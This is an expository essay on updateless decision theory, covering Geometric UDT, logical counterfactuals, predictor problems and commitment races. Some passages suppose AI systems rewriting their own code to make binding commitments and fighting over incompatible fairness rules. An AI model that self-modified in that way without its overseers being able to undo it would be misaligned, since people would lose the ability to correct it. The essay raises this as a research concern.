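A commenter on Demski's post asked why the AI would need to update at all, since a policy can already specify what to do in response to each thing it finds out. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) discusses an example that came out of this exchange. Programmers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they consider the two equally likely. The AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on, and will then fill the universe with one or the other. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling the universe with the one humans don't value is worth nothing.

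The third column of the table gives the expected value of each policy. The last column gives its value if, under each hypothesis, what the AI would have made in the other world matters just as much as what it makes in the actual one.

| Policy | What it makes | Each hypothesis cares about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Whatever humans value | 95 | 95 |
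| Always rainbows | Rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | Puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Do the opposite | Whatever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the third column, the commenter is right. Learning is the best policy, and the AI can follow it without changing its prior. In the last column, always making rainbows is best. If humans value rainbows, this policy is worth 100 for the actual world and another 100 for the world where they would have valued puppies. So the AI makes rainbows even after seeing that humans value puppies.

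Diffractor named hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbors". They can prevent learning even if they are only partly nosy. If each gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50k and learning is still worth 95. Always making rainbows is therefore better when k is above 0.9, which is the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows. If rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, k would only have to be above 0.09.

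Demski argues that someone can care about a world that isn't actual, because the actual world can contain good stand-ins for it, such as a detailed simulation, and because mathematics contains a description of both worlds. Someone who cares what happens in an abstract mathematical universe already has nosy values. Human values may be nosy in this way, so it would be risky to give hypotheses with such values a probability of zero.

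The same commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the nosy case. The commenter argued that if what is valued doesn't depend on which universe the AI is in under either hypothesis, the AI has no reason to find out, since rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds describe what people actually want. If the odds describe uncertainty about values that people already have, and those values favour puppies, the policy leads to a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided. The commenter's answer is correct for an agent that maximizes expected utility by the stated odds. Demski wants a guarantee that holds whichever values are the true ones, which maximizing expected utility doesn't provide.

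### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's proposed solution, Geometric UDT, treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between the hypotheses. If they fail to agree, the AI follows the policy π₀ of an agent who updates. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximizes the product of their gains over this fallback,

Πᵢ [EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(π₀)]

where EUᵢ is expected utility according to hypothesis i. This is the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. No hypothesis can end up with less than it would get from an agent who updates.

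With fully nosy hypotheses, every additional rainbow means fewer puppies, so no trade can benefit both hypotheses. The AI learns what humans value, or does something just as good under both. This is also a best policy under a slightly different prior, which gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 (about 47.4%), because each good then has the same expected value. Demski calls this kind of prior "fair" and the one with even odds "honest".

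Bargaining can also limit how often an agent pays Omega. Demski's 2024 post gives an example in which an agent has $500 and Omega will ask her for $100 five times, all based on the same coin flip. The agent maximizes the product of her final wealth if the coin lands heads and her final wealth if it lands tails.

| Times she pays | Wealth if the coin favours her | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
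| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice, whereas under ordinary UDT she would pay all five times. But this calculation uses a fallback of $0 on each side. If the fallback is to keep the $500, as it would be for an agent who updates, the unlucky side can only lose by paying, so it will never agree to pay.

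Whether she pays under Geometric UDT therefore depends on whether the two sides of the coin count as separate parties or belong to one hypothesis. *coherent care* says that she follows ordinary UDT if everything belongs to one hypothesis, and behaves like someone who updates on everything if the division is fine enough. The proposal replaces part of the problem of choosing a prior with the problem of deciding how to divide it.

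Demski lists another defect, which arises when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. No policy can benefit both, so the product of gains can't be above zero unless some hypothesis loses. The method is then indifferent between the fallback and a policy that benefits every other hypothesis. A broad enough set of hypotheses contains an opposite for every member. Demski suggests that the AI may have to bargain on behalf of a coalition that very probably includes human values, but has not worked this out.

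### Whether a prior can be mistaken

All these repairs assume that an agent is mistaken to make sacrifices for lizards. But if prior weights measure only how much she cares about each world, the reading Dai favoured in 2009, she is just being generous to lizards. We can call her mistaken only if there is a standard that her prior fails to meet.

When people say that UDT pays Omega, they assume a prior on which the coin is fair, although the coin was always going to land one way. Demski would call a coin fair if its toss fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and have no other pattern the agent could exploit.

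The question also came up in the discussion of Dai (2023), *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. A commenter argued that the prior is subjective and that none is best everywhere, since agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that prior weights most. The commenter hoped only to identify a class of acceptable priors, each within some constant factor of the others. Dai said that a subjective or arbitrary answer would be unsatisfying. He has also written that he isn't sure the prior is subjective, and that working out what it should be is a task for philosophy.

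A constant-factor difference between priors matters less for an agent that updates on evidence, because enough evidence can overcome it. Under UDT, the difference can permanently determine what the agent does. The AI that gives away its designer's $100 has a prior that differs from hers by only a constant factor, and nothing it learns will change its choice.

### Acting on very early beliefs

Cole Wyeth objects to UDT in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* because a prior that doesn't capture something about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Reasonable people with different priors tend to converge as they learn, but an updateless agent may never correct her mistakes. He also found that updateless theorists disagree about how far back the prior should go. On the strongest view, the prior should predate the agent's existence, since someone may have predicted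 her behaviour when deciding whether to create her. She would then choose her policy knowing nothing about the universe except what she can work out by pure reason.

Wyeth thinks that using early beliefs about mathematics makes this much worse. Suppose an agent once thought that 91 was probably prime, and Omega keeps asking her for $100 because it would have paid her $10,000 if 91 were prime. She has since noticed that 91 is 7 × 13, but she goes on paying if she still uses her early beliefs as her prior. Wyeth writes that she may follow a bad strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math".

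Demski had reached a similar conclusion in a comment on *policy selection solves most problems*, where he wrote that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs would not be good enough for an agent to recognize the relevant problems and decide what to do about them. UDT therefore needs a starting point late enough for sensible beliefs but early enough for useful commitments, and an agent may not know in advance when that is.

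One reply to Wyeth is that every mathematically possible universe may exist, in which case it could make sense to choose a policy for all of them. Wyeth doubts that they exist, and adds that even if they do, agents who care only about our universe should outcompete the others here. Dai answered that a theory containing all mathematical structures may be simpler than one that singles out ours, so an agent can't give it negligible weight. This supports using a broad prior, but it doesn't show that a particular agent's broad prior is good.

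Wyeth's alternative is for the agent to use EDT to choose a policy and commit to it, based on everything it knows at the time, including any mathematics it has already worked out. This approach is the "Son of EDT" from the earlier debate about commitment. Wyeth expects it to do well in problems like Newcomb's if the agent anticipated them, and to differ from UDT mainly in cases that date back to around the agent's creation.

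Wyeth acknowledges several weaknesses in the scheme. An agent who can modify herself freely might do so the moment she comes into existence, when she knows almost nothing, and so lock in the same kinds of error as UDT. He hopes she would have to do a lot of mathematics before seeing any reason to modify herself, and thinks nobody should let a new AI rewrite itself unless they can safely undo the changes and restart it. EDT is also not self-endorsing, so she might make a long series of increasingly strange modifications and end up with a policy that nobody understands. He calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and accepts that it may not amount to a unified theory of rationality. He doesn't claim that no useful unified theory exists, but he wouldn't be surprised if the part that can be unified looked a lot like EDT and the rest like Son of EDT.

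## Reasoning about logic and about other agents

An agent with a perfect prior would still have to know what would follow from each output her algorithm might return. In Dai's theory, a component called mathematical intuition, or M, estimates this, but nobody knows how to build it. The algorithm will return only one of those outputs, so M has to estimate what would follow from outputs that the algorithm can't return.

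### Supposing that an algorithm does what it doesn't do

Suppose a deterministic algorithm takes $10 when it could have taken $5. A slightly different past could have made a cup fall, but no different past would make the same algorithm return a different output for the same input. "It takes $5" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54". In a shorter version of their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles.

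Conditional probability doesn't help here. If the agent is certain that her algorithm won't return Y, the probability of any outcome given Y is zero divided by zero. She could leave a small probability for accidents, but she would then learn only what happens after accidents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who nearly always performs the worse of two acts, and performs the better one only if cosmic rays have damaged her. Suppose the better act is worth 10, the worse one is worth 9, and she would pay 3 to be repaired. Given that she performs the better act, she is damaged and pays for the repair, so the act seems to be worth 7.

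### The five-and-ten problem

The choice between $5 and $10 is a standard test for theories of logical counterfactuals. In the informal version on LessWrong's wiki page *5-and-10*, an agent knows that she always takes the larger sum. She supposes that she takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

The formal version depends on how logicians use "if". They count "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. "If 7 × 8 = 54, then I will be rich" is therefore true.

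Consider an agent who looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If she finds a proof that the $5 would leave her better off, she takes it, and otherwise she takes the $10. Let S be the statement:

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

If she finds a proof of S, she takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because she gets $5, and the second half is true because she doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, it is true, and she can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. With enough time to search, she finds the proof and takes the $5. Every statement she has proved is true, but she has treated a conditional with a false antecedent as information about what she would get by taking the $10.

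### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this trap. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and searches for a proof that the outcome would follow if the agent's algorithm returned that policy. It returns the first policy with such a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

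In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that one of the choices brings $10. If it could prove "if I take the $5, I get $10", it would take the $5 and get only $5, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so there is no such proof. There is a proof that taking the $10 brings $10, so the agent takes the $10.

The method also handles a blackmailer who has an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI would pay. The AI's best outcome is to lose nothing. There is a proof that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, because the blackmailer's copy of the code would refuse too, but no proof that a policy of paying does. The AI therefore refuses and never faces the virus.

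A causal decision theorist would turn down even a free modification that made her refuse the blackmailer. She regards the copy's choice as independent of hers, so she expects the modification to leave the blackmailer's forecast unchanged and to cost her $50 million if he releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that she might pay $49 million to avoid the modification if she is sure he will release the virus.

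They also report a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about how the procedure evaluates its own choices. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that the procedure doesn't return a certain policy. It could then also prove that returning this policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false antecedent. The procedure would therefore return the policy, which is a contradiction. So the procedure never finds such a proof about itself, and it reliably finds the best policy for which some outcome is provable.

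This protection disappears when the procedure evaluates a different algorithm. Suppose High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm always returns Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the algorithm doesn't return Med, and hence that if it returned Med, the outcome would be worth 3. The procedure may then pick Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means for such an algorithm to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

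The procedure also needs a device that can determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. And it needs proofs of particular outcomes, so it can't handle an environment that involves chance. An obvious alternative, computing expected utility conditional on the algorithm's returning each policy, brings back the division of zero by zero.

### Drawing a graph

The graph-based version of UDT uses a diagram like TDT's, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn and calculates the expected utility.

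This would work well if someone supplied the right diagram. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is better when their choices match more than 75% of the time, so the agent should cooperate. But the calculation needs a diagram with an arrow from her algorithm to the opponent's choice.

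Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody knows how to derive such arrows from a detailed physical description of the world. A method for doing this would have to recognize the agent's algorithm in a collection of molecules, even if someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. It would also have to represent opponents who use rough models of the agent without copying any of her code.

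### Later attempts

Another idea is to use proof length to tell genuine counterfactuals from misleading ones. Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture of this kind, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it. In the paper's example, act 2 is worth 5, while act 1 is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so would bring 10.

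Peano arithmetic is consistent whatever she does, so act 1 would intuitively bring 10. Yet one can prove that if she performs it, she gets 0. She would perform it only if there were a proof that it brings 10. Together with the fact that she performs it, that proof would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case she gets 0. The proof is valid, but the post argues that we should trust our intuition that she would not really get 0.

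The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. A logical inductor sets its probabilities through the bets of many simple traders, much as a market sets prices. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that spends all its money on conditional bets, which count only if the agent performs a certain act. The trader can make the better act look bad, so the agent avoids it. The bets on that act then don't count, so the trader keeps its money and can make the same bets again.

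One attempted fix is for the agent to act at random with a small probability, so that misleading bets sometimes lose. But a random act may have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows that the agent usually takes both boxes and can't foresee her random choices. Whenever she randomly takes one box, it is empty, and she learns that one-boxing pays nothing.

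If the predictor foresees the agent's random choices too, she finds $1,000,000 each time she takes one box and soon learns to do so. A researcher on learning theory made this point in a LessWrong discussion, and added that ordinary trial-and-error learning still fails in the counterfactual mugging. Someone else objected that UDT was supposed to give good advice in games played only once. The researcher replied that a decision theory has to explain how the agent learns her model of the world, and that repetition is the simplest way to give her evidence.

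### An agent who can simulate her predictor

Even if the agent could correctly calculate what follows from each output, calculating more might make her worse off. The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor step by step, while the predictor can't run her whole algorithm and can only reason about it in general terms.

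Suppose she does this and learns the predictor's forecast. The contents of the opaque box now seem to be a fixed fact, like the result of a sum, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that an agent like her would take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who could not run the simulation could still treat the forecast as depending on her choice, take one box and get $1,000,000.

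*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal cases in which both sides search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic and has as much time as it needs. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is stronger, and it proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
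| Stronger axioms, limited time | Weaker axioms, unlimited time | She takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| Weaker axioms, unlimited time | Stronger axioms, limited time | She takes both and gets $1,000 |

With the stronger axioms, the agent can prove that she will take one box if and only if the predictor can prove that she will, because she knows that the predictor's proofs are reliable and that it has time to trace her whole computation. She can therefore prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000.

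With the weaker axioms, she has time to trace the predictor's computation but can't prove that its reasoning is reliable. If the box is full, she finds a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, she finds a proof that taking both brings $1,000, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right for an agent who doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. It still seemed worrying that she could prove she would get nothing by one-boxing, but couldn't prove she would get $1,000,000.

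Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Vladimir Slepnev that has a similar result without boxes. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

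### Deciding before doing the mathematics

Logical updatelessness is meant to prevent such losses. The agent would decide how to use the results of her calculations before doing them, just as UDT has her decide how to respond to observations before she makes them. Suppose that before simulating the predictor, she thinks the forecast has a 95% chance of matching her choice. By those beliefs, one-boxing is the better policy, as in the original problem, and she would still one-box if she then ran the simulation.

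Ordinary UDT doesn't cover this because it treats the agent as already knowing all the mathematics she needs. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to Alexei, a video-game player who can hold a whole game in his mind. He knows how any given game would respond to every sequence of button presses, though he may not know which game he is playing. A real agent has to work out these responses as she goes.

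*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this makes planning harder. An agent who already knows all of mathematics is as capable at the start as she will ever be. She can write down a simple policy, and her later selves can follow it without thinking. If she instead learns mathematics over time, her later selves are smarter than her early self, who can't list the right response to every theorem they might prove. Her early self has to hand control to a complicated program that she doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to people directing an AI more capable than themselves.

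Demski proposed taking the early beliefs from a logical inductor that has not run for long. These beliefs are uninformed enough that they still correlate the agent's choice with the prediction, so an agent using them one-boxes. But, again, they may be too uninformed for other problems. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which came out of a discussion with Demski, reports growing doubt that anyone can achieve fully general logical updatelessness, rather than the partial kind this proposal provides.

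### Commitment races

The person who wrote 9 won by settling on a number without waiting to see what the agent would do. If both players try this, both can lose, as in the game of Chicken. The payoffs are the same as before, with 0 for each driver if both swerve. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice dares | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

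If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he will swerve, and she gets 1. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash. Let r be the probability that Bob commits himself without looking, and suppose that both drivers swerve if neither commits. Committing is worth (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r to Alice. Waiting is worth −r, since she must swerve if Bob has committed. She should therefore commit if r is below 10%.

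If each driver thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. Both commit and lose 10 each because, although they calculated correctly, they badly underestimated the chance that the other would commit.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences have a general incentive to commit themselves early, meaning before they have learned much about each other rather than early in clock time. An agent who thinks about a rival can discover the rival's commitment and may then have to give in to it, so she has a reason to commit before she thinks. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo worries that AI systems might do so while they still understand little about bargaining.

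Even agents who mean to be fair could end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which in effect gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the first AI can gain any amount x up to 10, which leaves 10 − x/4 for the second. The Nash solution gives them 10 and 7.5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 8 each. The first AI demands 10, the second demands 8, and each considers the other's demand bullying. They fight, although either division would have been better for both than fighting.

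One objection is that a clever AI would see such disasters coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may act before the AI is clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, and could show others that it had done so. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is big. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from the time of first hearing about the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

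A defender of UDT might answer that she doesn't need to race, because she can wait for a problem to arise and then do what she would have committed to earlier. In one exchange, a critic asked how much of her present knowledge she should imagine having had then. If she includes the knowledge that someone is threatening her, she would have committed to giving in, but if she leaves out too much, she may carry out a commitment that now looks foolish.

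### Whether an agent can learn without losing influence

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that no design removes this conflict. An agent who acts on a piece of information can respond well to it, but others may be able to steer her by controlling it. Ignoring the information prevents this, but she may then act badly when it matters. For example, in the earlier game against a predictor who might be reckless, whether Alice should respond to its move depended on how likely she thought it was to be reckless. Soto concluded that no rule for choosing which information to respond to is right for every prior.

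An agent who learns everything and then decides what to use still faces a tradeoff. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can influence it, and if it doesn't, she is ignoring the information. She can respond to some facts and not to others, but she has to choose which ones before she knows which will turn out to be useful.

Yudkowsky replied that UDT doesn't require an agent to avoid learning anything. An updateless agent reacts to each piece of information as her earlier self would have wanted, so it can't hurt her by making her abandon a good plan. Information can still hurt her if another agent punishes her just for having learned it, even though that agent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can plan to use what she learns, but objected that she has to choose the plan by her prior, and agents with different priors may choose plans that conflict.

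Another commenter proposed a better plan for Chicken. Alice should first offer to let a fair coin decide who swerves, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 0. If she finds that Bob has committed to daring, she should dare with some probability d, just large enough to leave him worse off than accepting the coin would have. His expected payoff is then (1 − d) − 10d = 1 − 11d, which is below 0 if d is above 1/11. If d is 10%, Bob's expected payoff is −0.1 and Alice's is −1.9. If Bob is writing a program to play for him and knows how hers works, he should write one that accepts the coin.

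Soto liked the idea but asked why Alice should still risk a crash after learning that Bob won't swerve, when she would lose only 1 by swerving. Bob might also commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his. Alice's plan deters him only if he takes it into account before he commits. If he is committed for some other reason, she loses an extra 0.9 on average without changing his behavior. The commenter had shown that good policies exist for players who can read each other's programs, and Soto accepted that such solutions may work for particular priors.

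Another suggestion, also raised in the debate about priors, was to update on calculations but not on observations. Thinking clearly would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by her own standards, so she would have no reason to commit before thinking. The commenter who favoured this accepted that such an agent would refuse to pay in a mugging based on a mathematical fact. Soto replied that the line between calculations and observations may not be sharp, and that other agents might still gain by committing before they calculate. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would adopt the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

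A more recent proposal, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, appeared in April 2025. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It relied on each side refusing to simulate the other until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might prevent disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly, as the demands for 10 and 8 do in the bargaining example.

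### A few undetected defectors

Dai's puzzle "2TDT-1CDT" imagines a large population in which most agents follow TDT or UDT and a few follow CDT. The agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs, without any threats. Everyone knows how many agents follow CDT, but nobody can tell which ones do.

Let c be the fraction who follow CDT. They always defect. If the others cooperate, the earlier payoffs give:

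Cooperator: 2(1 − c) + 0 · c = 2 − 2c
Defector: 3(1 − c) + 1 · c = 3 − 2c

The defectors do better by 1 whatever c is. If they make up 10% of the population, they average 2.8 and the cooperators average 1.8.

The cooperators know this, but an agent who follows UDT can't gain by joining the defectors. She expects the others who reason as she does to make the same choice, and if they all defect, everyone gets 1. Cooperating is better for her as long as 2 − 2c is above 1, which means that fewer than half the population are defectors. In a group of three with one defector, each of the other two meets the defector half the time, so cooperating gets them 1 on average, the same as if everyone defected.

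As in Dai's example of the two AI designers, a causal decision theorist gains nothing by becoming more like the majority if nobody can notice the change. This weakens the argument that agents who follow other theories would want to switch to something like UDT.

Yudkowsky suggested that the majority could discourage defectors by refusing to cooperate once there were too many of them. Slepnev pointed out that defectors might arise by mutation, which doesn't respond to incentives. He imagined a child named Bob who looks like everyone else but follows CDT, and asked what would stop evolution from producing more Bobs. If agents had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the share of defectors would grow from 1% to more than half in eleven generations. The majority would then stop cooperating, and everyone would get a payoff of 1.

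Some readers thought the puzzle showed only that agents benefit from hiding their code. Dai answered that no agent in the puzzle is deceived, since all of them have accurate beliefs about how common the defectors are. Others concluded that no decision theory does best in every population. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who defends UDT by comparing how well its followers do. Still, the cooperators get 1.8, which is better than the 1 they would get if everybody followed CDT.

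### Dai's list of difficulties

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai named seven unsolved problems. They include indexical values, the idea that approaches to anthropic reasoning are really preferences, logical counterfactuals, 2TDT-1CDT, and commitment races together with logical updatelessness. He also wrote that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven, and he was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track.

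The remaining problem is whether people can use UDT. The theory assumes that an agent has her own source code and can treat the links between her decisions and other people's as a well-defined mathematical question. People have no such code to examine, and Dai asked how they should reason about these links.

An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what the other player would do if she chose differently, and she can't simply infer this from statistics about past choices. Suppose 90% of people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and each decides independently. Two players then make the same choice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is above the 75% threshold. But the other player's choice isn't linked to hers, so defecting is worth 2.8 to her and cooperating 1.8.

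People can still use part of the theory when a problem's description specifies how decisions are linked. The absent-minded driver knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, so he can compare plans without reading his own code. It is much less clear what a person should assume about how a stranger reasons, even if both have read the same books on decision theory.

Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory by 2023 and turned to the nature of philosophical reasoning. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to others. The list includes decision theory and the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty. He also names UDT among the ideas that have their own problems.

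In the discussion of that post, someone asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein worked, had made progress on these problems. Dai answered that not much came to mind. He mentioned work on decision theory by people around the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, but most of it came after he had moved on, and he wasn't sure how much of it was progress. He now explained such problems mainly to make it less likely that people would build or deploy very capable AI without knowing about them, and no longer to get them solved faster.
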